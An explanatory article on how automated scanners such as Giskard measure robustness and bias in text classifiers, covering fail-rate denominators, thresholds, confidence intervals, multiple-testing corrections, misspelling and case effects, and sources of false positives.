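Both figures for gender are correct. Swapping a gendered word changes the prediction for 9.5% of the texts that contain one, or 1.4% of the whole dataset. The 1.4% is useful for estimating how much of the model's total output could be affected. The 9.5% is more relevant to discrimination, because a low share of the whole dataset doesn't make the changes matter less to the people described in the affected texts.

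The choice of denominator can decide whether a model passes a test. In Giskard's *Twitter sentiment analysis using RoBERTa model [HuggingFace]*, 18 of 500 tweets mentioned a religion that the program could swap, and the prediction stayed the same for 13 of them. The model failed because only 72% of predictions were unchanged and the test required 95%. If the program had divided by all 500 tweets, the same five changed predictions would have left 99% unchanged, and the model would have passed.

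The scanner also limits the number of pairs, apparently to 1,000 by default. It seems to apply this limit after selecting the texts that a transformation alters. In Giskard's scan of tweets, the gender swap covered exactly 1,000 tweets. If the scanner had drawn 1,000 tweets before looking for gendered words, all of them would have had to contain one, which is very unlikely.

Because of the limit, the "share of dataset" in a report can be misleading. One of Giskard's reports lists 1,000 texts for upper case and gives this as 0.4% of the dataset, which means the dataset held roughly 250,000 texts. Upper case could have altered far more than 1,000 of them, because nearly every text contains a lower-case letter, but the scanner tested only 1,000. Multiplying the fail rate by the share of the dataset, as for the 818 texts above, makes sense only when the number of tested texts is below the limit.

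### When does a fail rate become an issue?

Giskard's reference page gives no default for the threshold, but the published reports suggest it is 0.05. The lowest fail rate among the issues in six of these reports is 5.02%, from a gender swap that changed 21 of 418 predictions in a scan by Giskard. The tests that Giskard generates from a scan are also consistent with 0.05, since they require at least 95% of predictions to stay the same.

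Each issue also has a severity level, medium or major. The same six reports contain 28 issues from altered texts, 13 medium and 15 major. The highest fail rate labelled medium is 9.5%, and the lowest labelled major is 11.0%. The cut-off is probably 10%, twice the threshold, although any value between those two rates would fit. Checking Giskard's source code would establish both the threshold and the cut-off.

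With a threshold of 0.05, one changed prediction can determine whether an issue is reported. If the gender swap had changed 20 of the 418 predictions instead of 21, the fail rate would have been 4.8% and the report would not have listed the issue. If a transformation has no entry, a reader cannot tell whether its fail rate was zero or 4.9%.

A missing entry can have other causes. According to Giskard's *Model Scanner*, the scanner logs errors and continues by default, so the list of issues may not show that a detector crashed. The scanner also reports at most 15 issues per detector. This limit doesn't matter for a model with one text column, since the published reports contain at most seven robustness issues each. But the scanner tests each column separately, so three text columns and seven transformations could produce 21 issues, six of which would not appear.

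Users can set their own thresholds. Giskard's *Advanced scan usage* shows how to pass different settings to each detector, so a company could tolerate a 10% fail rate for capitalization and typos but only 2% for gender, nationality and religion.

Departing from a single threshold makes sense because some alterations are much more common in real use than others. Suppose 1% of a model's users write entirely in capitals, while 30% make typing errors about as often as the scanner inserts them. At the fail rates in the report on 324 texts, capitals would change about 0.01 × 48.1% ≈ 0.5% of all predictions, and typing errors about 0.30 × 13.1% ≈ 3.9%. Typing errors would change about eight times as many predictions, despite their much lower fail rate. Giskard's severity levels can't reflect this because the scanner has no information about how the users write.

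### Opposite meanings of "threshold"

After a scan, Giskard can turn the issues into a suite of tests that developers rerun whenever they change the model. In the suite, "threshold" means the minimum share of unchanged predictions, so a higher threshold is stricter, unlike in the scan, where a lower one is.

Copying the scan's threshold of 0.05 into the suite creates a test that passes if more than 5% of predictions stay the same, which is true of almost any model. If the suite's threshold of 0.95 is copied into the scan, the scan reports an issue only when more than 95% of predictions change.

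The generated tests set the threshold to 0.95, but a developer who writes the same test by hand without specifying a value gets the default of 0.5. In the report on 324 texts, Giskard's most severe result was for converting text to upper case, which changed 48.1% of the predictions. The other 51.9% stayed the same, so the model would pass the hand-written test at the default threshold.

The suite contains tests only for the issues that the scan found, so all seven tests in the Twitter example failed when Giskard first ran them on the same model. They can show whether a later version of the model does better on those seven transformations, but a developer needs to repeat the full scan to check whether it has become worse at something it used to handle well.

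LangTest's pass rate threshold is a minimum, like the threshold in Giskard's suite, but users set it separately for each type of test. In the sample report from John Snow Labs, the model passes the punctuation test despite 45 failures in 297 pairs. Giskard would compute a fail rate of 15.2% from the same counts and report a major issue.

| | Giskard's scan | Giskard's generated suite | LangTest's example |
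|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share changed | Share unchanged | Share passed |
| Limit | At most 5% | More than 95% | At least 75% |
| Highest fail rate that passes | 5% | Just under 5% | 25% |
| Verdict on 45 failures in 297 | Major issue | Fail | Pass |

Neither company gives evidence that its limit separates good models from bad ones. The 75% and the other figures in that sample report seem to be illustrative. The next row, which tests names common among Asian Americans, lists 110 failures and 169 passes. That is a pass rate of 61%, but the table shows 65%. The model fails the test at either rate, because the minimum is 80%.

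### How precise is a fail rate?

A fail rate from a few dozen texts is a rough estimate of the rate that the same model would have on many more texts of the same kind. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeatedly drew new samples and computed such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula works well for small samples and low rates. With *p* for the observed fail rate, *n* for the number of pairs and *z* = 1.96, the limits of the interval are

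[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the religion swap that changed 5 of 22 predictions, *p* is 0.227 and the formula gives (0.315 ± 0.196)/1.175, an interval from 10.1% to 43.4%. For the gender swap that changed 21 of 418, it gives (0.0548 ± 0.0214)/1.009, or 3.3% to 7.6%. These are the intervals for all five bias issues in the two reports:

| Swap | Changed | Fail rate | 95% interval | Level |
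|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 5 of 22 | 22.7% | 10.1–43.4% | Major |
| Country | 12 of 81 | 14.8% | 8.7–24.1% | Major |
| Gender | 78 of 818 | 9.5% | 7.7–11.7% | Medium |
| Religion | 6 of 85 | 7.1% | 3.3–14.6% | Medium |
| Gender | 21 of 418 | 5.0% | 3.3–7.6% | Medium |

The five violations in 22 pairs are good evidence that the true rate is above 5%, but it could be 12% or 40%. For the 21 violations in 418 pairs, the interval includes values on both sides of 5%, so the true rate could be above or below it. The six violations in 85 pairs are even less informative, because they are compatible with no issue, a medium one or a major one.

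Small samples make it more likely that a sound model is reported and that a fragile one passes. With 22 pairs, one changed prediction gives a fail rate of 4.5% and two give 9.1%, so two changes are enough to trigger an issue. A model with a true fail rate of 4%, which should pass, has a 22% chance of being reported. With 1,000 pairs, that chance is about 5%. A model with a true rate of 8% has a 47% chance of passing a test with 22 pairs, but almost no chance of passing one with 1,000.

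These calculations assume that the tested texts are a random sample of the texts the model will process. Giskard's Twitter example uses the first 500 rows of a dataset, which may not resemble the rest. The intervals also leave out the variation between random seeds.

Some tests in Giskard's catalogue take sample size into account. One uses a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, on the probabilities that the model assigns to a class before and after the alteration. The model passes only if there is statistically significant evidence that the two averages differ by less than 0.1, so a handful of texts will rarely be enough for a pass. But the test can miss changes that cancel out. If an alteration raises the probability by 0.3 for half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the average stays the same, although many of the predicted classes may have changed.

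### Testing many transformations at once

A scan compares many fail rates with the threshold, and each comparison is another opportunity for a chance result. The published reports contain issues from seven robustness transformations and three bias transformations. Suppose a model has a true fail rate of 4% on all ten, and the scanner tests each on 1,000 pairs. Each transformation then has about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one issue would be

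1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In practice the results are not independent, because the scanner uses many of the same texts for several transformations. In Giskard's scan of tweets, the prediction for one tweet about a cash crunch in Saudi Arabia changed from negative to neutral in both upper case and title case. The classifier had given "negative" a probability of only 0.57, so a small change was probably enough to alter the prediction. This overlap makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than 40%, but false alarms also tend to occur together, so seven robustness issues in a Giskard report are not seven independent pieces of evidence against the model.

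Giskard's developers knew of a similar problem in the scan's performance detector, which searches for groups of texts on which the model is less accurate. After a user raised it on Reddit, mattbit (2023), in *[GSK-1279] More rigorous evaluation of significance of performance metrics*, wrote that comparing many groups and measures without a correction could produce many false positives. Giskard then added the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the performance detector as an optional correction. It is off by default because some of the measures are difficult to test statistically. The text perturbation detector has no such option.

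The procedure would be easier to apply to fail rates, since they are simple proportions. For each of *m* transformations, a tester calculates a *p*-value, the probability of at least as many violations as observed if the true fail rate were exactly 5%. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position *k*, that is no greater than *k* × 0.05/*m*. The tester keeps the issues up to that position and drops the rest. This limits the average share of false discoveries among the remaining issues to at most 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

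The Giskard report on the dataset of about 250,000 texts lists five robustness issues, each from 1,000 pairs. If the scan ran ten transformations, the procedure works out like this:

| Transformation | Violations | *p*-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper case | 252 | < 0.0001 | 0.005 | Keep |
| Title case | 137 | < 0.0001 | 0.010 | Keep |
| Accent removal | 83 | < 0.0001 | 0.015 | Keep |
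| Lower case | 62 | 0.05 | 0.020 | Drop |
| Punctuation removal | 51 | 0.46 | 0.025 | Drop |

Three of the five issues remain. The other two do not count as passes, because their true fail rates may still be above 5%. The scan tested too few texts to establish that they are.

Selection also affects the size of the reported rates. In the discussion below mattbit's post, the user kddubey pointed out that when a tool examines hundreds of combinations and shows the worst ones, the differences are probably exaggerated. With only ten transformations and 1,000 pairs each, the exaggeration should be small. It could be large for the religion and country swaps, where a few unlucky texts can push a transformation to the top of the list. kddubey suggested checking the tool's alerts against a second, independent set of texts. That works here too, and a developer can rerun only the transformations that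 produced issues, on texts that the first scan did not use.

### A fail rate is not a loss of accuracy

A fail rate of 13% does not mean that the model's accuracy falls by 13 percentage points. A prediction can change from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong class to another. If *b*, *g* and *w* are the shares of tested texts in which these three changes occur, then

fail rate = *b* + *g* + *w*

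loss of accuracy = *b* − *g*

Suppose an alteration changes 100 of 1,000 predictions. Sixty go from right to wrong, 30 from wrong to right, and ten from one wrong class to another. The fail rate is 10%, but accuracy falls by only three percentage points. Accuracy can never fall by more than the fail rate, and it can be higher on the altered texts than on the originals.

Someone who knows the model's accuracy on the source texts can narrow this down. Predictions that were wrong to begin with are the only ones that can improve, so an accuracy of *a* implies that *g* + *w* is at most 1 − *a*. It follows that

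loss of accuracy ≥ fail rate − 2(1 − *a*)

If a model is 95% accurate and has a fail rate of 48%, its accuracy must fall by at least 38 percentage points. But if the model is 70% accurate and the fail rate is 13%, the formula gives no useful limit, and accuracy may rise.

Measuring the loss in performance directly requires labels for the texts. Explabox, a Python toolkit for examining text models, reports how well a model performs on a labelled test set when the inputs change. This tells a developer how much worse the model would do its job, but it can hide a lot of instability. If swapping "she" and "he" changed 5% of predictions from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, but the fail rate would be 10%.

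A low fail rate is a good sign only if the model is also accurate. A sentiment classifier that labels every text "positive", for example, has a fail rate of zero.

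## What have scans of widely used text classifiers found?

Giskard scanned some of the most popular text classifiers on Hugging Face. In *Giskard Bot*, Martial and Xiao found robustness issues in over 90% of the models and sensitivity to typing errors in 9 out of 11. This is a historical result, since their article is undated and the classifiers are small by current standards.

Martial and Xiao chose popular English text classifiers trained on public datasets. Their title mentions ten models, but their table lists eleven, and "over 90%" means 10 of 11. All eleven derive from BERT or RoBERTa. Four classify financial news, and another four come from Cardiff NLP, a research group that trains models on tweets. Even if the eleven were a random sample of popular classifiers, the 95% confidence interval for 10 of 11 would be 62% to 98%.

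Giskard accounts also posted reports on the models' discussion pages. The last column gives those reports' results, which don't always match the survey's.

| Model | Robustness issues in the survey | Results in individual reports |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 1 | Typing errors 13.0% |
| Multilingual DistilBERT, sentiment | 1 | 5 issues, upper case 39.3% |
| Twitter RoBERTa, irony | 1 | None in one scan, 5 in another |
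| RoBERTa, emotions | 0 | None |
| DistilRoBERTa, financial news | 1 | Upper case 30.1% |
| Twitter RoBERTa, sentiment | 1 | None in one scan, 5 in another |
| FinancialBERT | 1 | None in one scan, 3 in another |
| FinBERT-tone | 1 | Typing errors 9.0% |
| FinBERT | 1 | Typing errors 5.3% to 11.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, sentiment | 2 | 6 issues, upper case 20.7% |
| Twitter RoBERTa, offensive language | 1 | 3 issues, upper case 7.9% |

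Giskard sells testing software, so a finding that nearly all popular models are flawed is good publicity for it. At least one of the article's headline figures relies on a generous count. Martial and Xiao write that over half of the sentiment models showed ethical bias, but their table shows it in three of eight. The claim holds only if the four financial models don't count as sentiment models.

### The DistilBERT report

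DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Its version for film reviews was the most popular text classifier on Hugging Face at the time of the survey. In giskard-bot's report, the only issue listed was that typing errors changed 104 of the model's 800 predictions (13.0%). The report covers the SST-2 validation set, although Martial and Xiao say they used test data for the non-financial models. The reason is probably that the SST-2 test labels are not public.

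The report shows three of the 104 pairs:

| Source text (shortened) | Misspellings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| we root for (clara and paul) … though perhaps it's an emotion closer to pity | htough, emotiom | Positive, 0.96 | Negative, 0.99 |
| the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve … | ekotions, andw ill, wgo | Positive, 1.00 | Negative, 0.60 |
| holden caulfield did it better | holdsn, caulfkeld, t | Positive, 0.99 | Negative, 1.00 |

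The first pair is a real failure. The reviewer likes the characters but pities them, which Martial and Xiao call "somewhat positive", and a person might reasonably disagree with that label. But "htough" and "emotiom" are easy to read, and two small misspellings should not move the classifier from near certainty in one direction to near certainty in the other.

The second sentence praises the film's emotional force, so the original prediction was right and the new one is wrong. A person can still read the altered text with slightly more effort. The program swapped the "w" of "will" with the space before it, leaving "ill" as a separate word, which may have helped push the prediction towards negative.

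In the third pair, DistilBERT was wrong about the clean text and right about the misspelt one. Holden Caulfield narrates *The Catcher in the Rye*, and the reviewer means that the novel did the same thing better than the film. SST-2 labels the sentence negative, as Giskard's *Report for textattack/bert-base-uncased-SST-2* shows. The altered text is also the hardest of the three to read, particularly for someone who doesn't recognise the name. The pair is still evidence that the model is unstable, even though the typing errors corrected its prediction.

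The report doesn't give the labels, so it doesn't show how many of the other 101 changes were improvements. The report on the textattack model, a similar but full-size BERT trained on the same reviews, allows a rough estimate for that model. Typing errors changed 100 of its 800 predictions. Its precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 92% to 93%, assuming that about half the reviews are positive, so it misclassifies about 65 of the 872 source texts. Only those predictions can improve, so at least about 35 of the 100 changes must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. The true number is probably much higher, since the typing errors are unlikely to have changed every wrong prediction.

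### Why can a misspelling change a prediction?

Before a model like BERT processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer words consist of several. Martial and Xiao give the example of "I love HuggingFace", which becomes "I", "love", "H", "ugging" and "Face". The same sentence with two typing errors, "I lpve HiggingFace", becomes "I", "lp", "ve", "H", "ig", "ging" and "Face".

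BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then repeats this with the rest. Suppose a small vocabulary contains "emotion", "emot", "io" and "m". The tokenizer keeps "emotion" as one token but splits the misspelling "emotiom" into three, "emot", "io" and "m".

The model learns a vector for each token from the sentences where that token occurs. The vector for "emotion" reflects many sentences about feelings. The vectors for "io" and "m" reflect unrelated words that contain those fragments, so the meaning has to come from the rest of the sentence. That context is often enough, and 696 of DistilBERT's 800 predictions stayed the same.

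It is harder when the misspelt word expresses the verdict. In one of the textattack model's failures, a reviewer lists a film's qualities, including its "chilly production" and "lurid topic", and concludes that they "prove recommendation enough". The program changed "recommendation" to "rrcommendatioh", and the prediction went from positive (1.00) to negative (0.98), probably because "chilly" and "lurid" then had the most influence.

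Giskard's *Report for ProsusAI/finbert* contains a similar case for FinBERT, a BERT model for financial sentiment. A company reported a cash flow of 7.4 million euros, compared with a negative 68.6 million in an earlier quarter. Five misspellings changed the prediction from positive to negative. They left the word "negative" intact but turned "compared", which tied it to the earlier quarter, into "comlared".

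Martial and Xiao suggest tokenisation as an explanation but do not test it. The full version of the DistilBERT report, Giskard's *1 issue detected*, lists other possible causes, including too little variety in the training data and too much reliance on particular words. These are compatible with the tokenisation explanation, because a model that had seen more misspellings in training would have learned more about the pieces the tokenizer splits them into.

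### Cased and uncased models

Both film review models are "uncased", meaning that the tokenizer converts all letters to lower case before splitting the text. "INCREASE", "Increase" and "increase" therefore become the same tokens. As with the hotel review model, changes of case cannot affect the prediction, so the fail rate for upper case, lower case and title case must be zero. BERT's standard uncased tokenizer also removes accents, so the fail rate for accent removal must be zero too.

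Uncased models normally lower-case their input, which explains why typing errors are so often their only robustness issue. In Giskard's *Report for nateraw/bert-base-uncased-emotion*, typing errors changed 182 of 1,000 predictions, and no other transformation in the robustness part exceeded the threshold. However, lower-casing depends on the tokenizer's settings. Without it, words with capitals won't match the model's vocabulary, and the tokenizer replaces most of them with a single "unknown" token. A high fail rate for capitals in an uncased model is therefore a reason to check how the tester loaded it.

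Cased models preserve capitals, and a word in upper case often splits into unfamiliar pieces, as a misspelt word does. The multilingual DistilBERT in the survey is cased, and inoki-giskard's *Report for lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* found a fail rate of 39.3% when text was converted to upper case. Some of these failures are hard to excuse because the capitals don't change the meaning. In Giskard's *Report for mrm8488/distilroberta-finetuned-financial-news-sentiment-analysis*, the model labelled "Net sales will, however, increase from 2005" positive and the same sentence in capitals neutral, both with complete confidence. Upper case changed 301 of this model's 1,000 predictions, while the scan reported no issue for typing errors.

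Counting issues is a poor way to compare a cased model with an uncased one. The uncased model ignores capitals, so it can't fail several of the tests, but it also loses any information that capitals carry.

### Scans that contradict each other

Giskard scanned several of the models more than once. Its *Report for cardiffnlp/twitter-roberta-base-irony* lists no robustness issues, but another Giskard report on the same model lists five, including one where converting the text to upper case changed 192 of 953 predictions. The same tweet appears in row 686 of both reports, so they almost certainly cover the same data.

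Two Giskard scans of FinancialBERT on the same set of sentences gave different results. *Report for ahmedrachid/FinancialBERT-Sentiment-Analysis* lists no issues. The second scan found three robustness issues, and converting the text to title case changed 416 of 1,000 predictions.

A fail rate of 20% or 40% doesn't drop below 5% by chance in samples of this size. The robustness detector may have crashed during the clean scans without stopping them, since the scanner logs errors and continues. Giskard may also have changed the scan's settings between runs, or the models' owners may have changed the files.

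This makes the survey's one clean result less convincing. Giskard's *Report for SamLowe/roberta-base-go_emotions* lists a bias issue for the emotion model but no robustness issue. The clean report on the irony model has the same pattern, as does Giskard's *Report for cardiffnlp/twitter-roberta-base-sentiment-latest*, which covers the Twitter sentiment model's test data. But on that model's validation data, Giskard's *Model vulnerabilities detected* gives fail rates of 14.7% for upper case and 12.8% for typing errors. The emotion model may be robust, but it would be surprising if typing errors rarely changed predictions as uncertain as the three in its bias examples, which have probabilities between 0.37 and 0.52 on the source texts.

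The number of issues also varies. The survey counts two for XLM-RoBERTa, but a separate Giskard report lists six. It counts one for the offensive language model, but Giskard's *Report for cardiffnlp/twitter-roberta-base-offensive* lists three. Typing errors are the mildest of those three, at 41 of 805 predictions (just over 5%). The survey's counts are too unreliable to rank the models. The claim that typing errors are a common weakness is somewhat better supported, because individual reports show this weakness in six of the eleven models, though not in every scan.

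### Scans on training data

Martial and Xiao scanned the financial models on the training split of Financial PhraseBank, a collection of English news sentences about companies listed in Helsinki, because the dataset has no test split. FinBERT was trained on this dataset. Models tend to be more confident on text they were trained on, so a typo is less likely to change their predictions, and the scan probably underestimates how often FinBERT fails on new text.

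FinBERT-tone, which according to Martial and Xiao learned from American earnings calls and analyst reports instead, offers a rough comparison. In Giskard's *Report for yiyanghkust/finbert-tone*, typing errors changed 9.0% of its predictions on the sentences whose label every annotator agreed on. For FinBERT the rate was 6.2% in one scan and 5.3% in another by Giskard, a difference that could easily be chance. FinBERT-tone's higher rate fits the idea that familiarity with the sentences helps, but the two models also have different vocabularies.

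The choice of sentences matters at least as much. Financial PhraseBank comes in four versions, according to how many annotators had to agree on a sentence's label:

| Minimum agreement | FinBERT predictions changed by typing errors |
|---|---|
| All annotators | 62 of 1,000 (53 in the other scan) |
| 75% | 93 of 1,000 |
| 66% | 100 of 1,000 |
| 50% | 113 of 1,000 |

The lower three rows come from separate scans in *Report for ProsusAI/finbert*, two by Giskard and one by inoki-giskard. Sentences that people disagree about are probably also closer to the model's boundary between two classes, so smaller changes to the text can switch the predicted class. Each looser version also includes the sentences from the stricter ones, so the rate for the disputed sentences alone must be higher than 11.3%. Scanning only clear-cut examples will make a model look more robust than it is.

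*Battle of Transformers*, a paper in a 2024 Swiss Finance Institute series, provides independent evidence on FinBERT. It found that deliberate attacks could change the predictions of FinBERT and FinGPT, a larger financial language model, for a substantial share of sentences in three datasets. *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, by tommijohnsen, describes what appears to be the same study. GPT-4o wrote paraphrases, and the attack chose those that GPT-4o rated as close to the original but the target model treated as very different. FinBERT's prediction changed for 30% of the attacked sentences from Financial PhraseBank, and for 54% and 50% in two datasets that were new to it.

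The gap between 30% and about 50% supports the suspicion that tests on training data are too lenient, although one of the new datasets consists of tweets, which are also harder in other ways. These rates are not comparable with Giskard's 5% to 11%, because the attack searched for paraphrases that would cause a failure. GPT-4o also checked whether each paraphrase preserved the sentiment, so any mistakes it made would inflate the rates.

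### Can developers fix the problem?

Martial and Xiao recommend two remedies for sensitivity to typing errors. The first is to train the model on both the original texts and misspelt copies with the same labels. A program can make the copies by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The model then learns that "emot", "io" and "m" together can mean the same as "emotion".

The second is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the model. The program replaces each unknown word with the dictionary word at the smallest Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. "Emotiom" is one replacement away from "emotion", so this correction works.

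It works less well on the rest of the DistilBERT examples. "Htough" is two replacements away from "though" but only one deletion away from "tough", so the program would choose the wrong word. "Wgo" is equally close to "who", "ago" and "ego". In "andw ill", the program would correct "andw" to "and" but leave "ill" unchanged, because it is a real word. A corrector that considers the whole sentence would do better, but it would be a second model that also makes errors.

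Martial and Xiao call these "very standard ideas" that "can go a long way", but they give no fail rates from before and after either remedy. A developer could easily measure the effect by retraining the model and repeating the scan on the same texts with the same seed. The developer should also scan with a different source of errors, such as TextFlint's dictionary of real misspellings. If the fail rate falls only for the kind of typing errors used in training, the model has learned to handle the generator's errors and may be no better at handling what its users type.

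## Why can a reported failure be a false positive?

Before retraining a model because of a scan, a developer should check that the reported failures are faults. A violation is a false positive if the model's output should have changed, or if it did not really change. An issue is a false positive if the model's true fail rate, counting only genuine violations, is below the threshold.

A reported issue can still be real even if a few of its violations are invalid. When Giskard scanned a sentiment classifier for tweets, adding typos changed 125 of 1,000 predictions. At least 79 of those 125 pairs would have to be invalid for the rate among the remaining pairs to fall below 5%. Swapping gender changed 52 of 1,000 predictions, so three invalid pairs would be enough.

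Two of the report's three gender-swap examples are invalid. The program mistook the verb "miss" for a title and replaced it with "mr.", so "Don't miss it!" became "Don't mr. it!" and "you miss his U.S. open challenges" became "you mr. her U.S. open challenges". Without these two pairs, 50 violations remain in 998 pairs, or 5.01%. If one of the 49 violations not shown in the report also has this defect, the rate falls below 5% and the report should not list the issue.

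### The transformation damaged the text

In one of LLMORPH's tests, a misspelling function turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Cho and colleagues cite this as a transformation that changes too much. Someone who saw only the second version could not be sure what it meant. If a model answers "Santiago" to the first and asks for clarification of the second, it has handled both sensibly, but the test counts the difference as a violation.

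Synonym swaps more often produce readable text with a different meaning. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from several testing techniques. One technique changed "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork", which turns a complaint into praise. Another replaced "charged" with "indicted", a synonym only in the legal sense, and produced a question about whether it is all right to leave an iPhone plugged in "after 100% indicted".

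A small change of fact can also cause a false positive. One test of logical inference paired "British action wouldn't have mattered" with a contradictory sentence, "British action would have made a big difference". The technique changed "British" to "Welsh" in the first sentence only. The two sentences were then about different things, so it was reasonable for a model to stop labelling them a contradiction.

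Huang and colleagues define a false alarm formally. Let *x* be the source text, *x*′ the follow-up text, *f* the model and *c* the correct label. A violation is a false alarm if

*c*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*′)

In other words, the alteration changed the correct label and the model gave the new one. This description fits "sparkling" well, but it excludes text so garbled that it has no correct label, and text that keeps its label but that nobody would write. For example, one technique changed the opening of a review from "I went to Danny's this weekend to get an oil change" to "My gone to work this weekend to do an oil change". Huang and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "unnatural". A changed prediction on that review may be a real error, but it is poor evidence of how the model will handle reviews from actual customers.

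A transformation can also cause a false positive by changing too little when the output is supposed to change. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents NLPLego, a tool that adds phrases to a simple sentence. In one of its tests, the added phrase was supposed to produce a different question. But the tool only inserted "(commercial pilot program)" after the abbreviation "CPL", so a model was right to treat the two questions as equivalent.

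### The alteration matters for the task

A reported failure can be a false positive even when the follow-up text is readable, because the change to the text may justify a different prediction. Martial and Xiao warn that automated scans can produce false positives for this reason, and that sensitivity to capitals or punctuation may be "an actual feature of your model". In their first example, a person might find "hello are you there" harmless and "hello???? are you there???" offensive, so a model that detects offensive tweets may be correct to change its prediction when the scanner removes the question marks. In their second, "are you being real?" can express surprise, while "ARE YOU BEING REAL?" can express anger.

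In a milder case from Giskard's scan of tweets, a tweet describes a bookstore packed with students buying warm clothes "for the game this Saturday!" Removing the exclamation mark changed the prediction from positive (0.67) to neutral (0.60). The mark is the main sign of enthusiasm in the tweet, so both predictions are reasonable.

The direction of the change is a good test of this defence. If capitals are a form of shouting, they should make a tweet more offensive, so a change to "offensive" may be justified, but a change to "non-offensive" is hard to defend. When Giskard scanned the offensive language model that Martial and Xiao use as their example, upper case changed 123 of 1,000 predictions. In all three pairs that the report shows, the prediction went from offensive to non-offensive. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who has all 123 can count the changes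 in each direction.

A tester who thinks that capitals express anger can therefore replace the invariance test with a directional one, which allows capitals to raise a tweet's predicted offensiveness but not lower it. This is better than dropping the transformation, because the test still catches cases where the model rates a tweet as less offensive in capitals.

A change that is harmless in one task can affect the correct output in another. Cho and colleagues point out that "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" have the same answer, but that changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may raise the sentiment score. A test can also wrongly require the output to change. Ji and colleagues found that 90% of the failed sentiment tests they generated with CheckList involved an added negation, which was supposed to change the sentiment. But negating a statement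 of fact often leaves the sentiment the same. "The film is set in Rome" and "The film is not set in Rome" are equally neutral.

### The comparison of outputs was wrong

When the outputs are free text, the comparison between them can be wrong. LLMORPH treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity score is above 0.8. Cho and colleagues found that this check sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another wording of the same answer. In a test about the relation between Charles I and Charles II, one answer may be "son" and the other "successor". Both are correct, but the comparison counts the difference as a violation.

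Comparing an answer with a list of accepted answers can also reject a correct answer. Ji and colleagues classified the false positives in their reading comprehension tests, and in 9% of them the model's answer was correct but missing from the list. In 55%, a change of meaning had also changed the correct answer.

A poor method of scoring answers can make a model look extremely fragile. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions scores a model by the probability it assigns to each option, not by its written answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's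 written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

Some sensitivity to wording remains even when answers are marked well. For the mathematics benchmark, the conventional method already recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as those of the language model judge. Human markers also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark and found that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. On the hardest science benchmark, this happened for 48%. A fail rate counts these individual changes, which can occur even when average accuracy stays almost constant.

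### The model would have changed its answer anyway

Suppose a language model that chooses its words partly at random labels a certain review "positive" 90% of the time and "negative" 10% of the time. Two runs on exactly the same text will then disagree with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

If a scanner runs the model once on the source text and once on the follow-up text, it can't separate this randomness from the effect of the alteration. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose drawing several answers to each text. Their method measures how similar the answers to the source text are to each other, then how similar they are to the answers to the follow-up text. If the alteration has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. To decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce,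 the program pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and repeats the measurement. After *B* random splits, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of splits with at least as large a difference) / (1 + *B*)

The calculation is simpler for a model that returns a label, because the tester only has to count. Suppose ten runs on the source text give nine "positive" labels and ten on the follow-up text give three. Randomly splitting the 20 labels into two groups of ten would produce a difference at least this large only about 2% of the time, so the alteration probably had an effect. If the counts were nine and seven, the probability would be 58%, so the difference could easily be chance.

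Cho and colleagues took 99,099 violations and ran the input pair for each one nine more times. The violation occurred in all ten runs in 28% of cases and in at least six runs in 62%. They conclude that randomness does not explain the failures. This is fair for the majority, but the other 38% of violations occurred in five runs or fewer, including 8% that never occurred again.

A violation that recurs in every run may still be a false positive, because repeating the test rules out randomness but not a faulty transformation. Among the violations that Cho and colleagues checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a faulty transformation occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine ones.

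BERT-type classifiers normally give the same output for the same input, so this problem rarely affects them. One pair in Giskard's scan of the offensive language model looks like an exception, because the source text and the misspelt text are identical in the report but the prediction changed from offensive (0.53) to non-offensive (0.55). Most likely, the program inserted an extra space, which web pages don't display. Running the model twice on the source text would show whether its output varies for the same input.

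### The fail rate crossed the threshold by chance

An issue can be a false positive even if every violation behind it is genuine. The model may have failed more often on the sampled texts than it would on others. Small samples make this likely, as the confidence intervals for the religion swaps showed.

In an extreme case, the scan of the offensive language model reported an issue because swapping countries changed one of 77 predictions, a fail rate of 1.3%. Most of Giskard's published reports fit a 5% threshold, so this scan must have used a much lower one for bias. A model with a true fail rate of only 0.5% would have a 32% chance of at least one changed prediction in 77 pairs (1 − 0.995⁷⁷).

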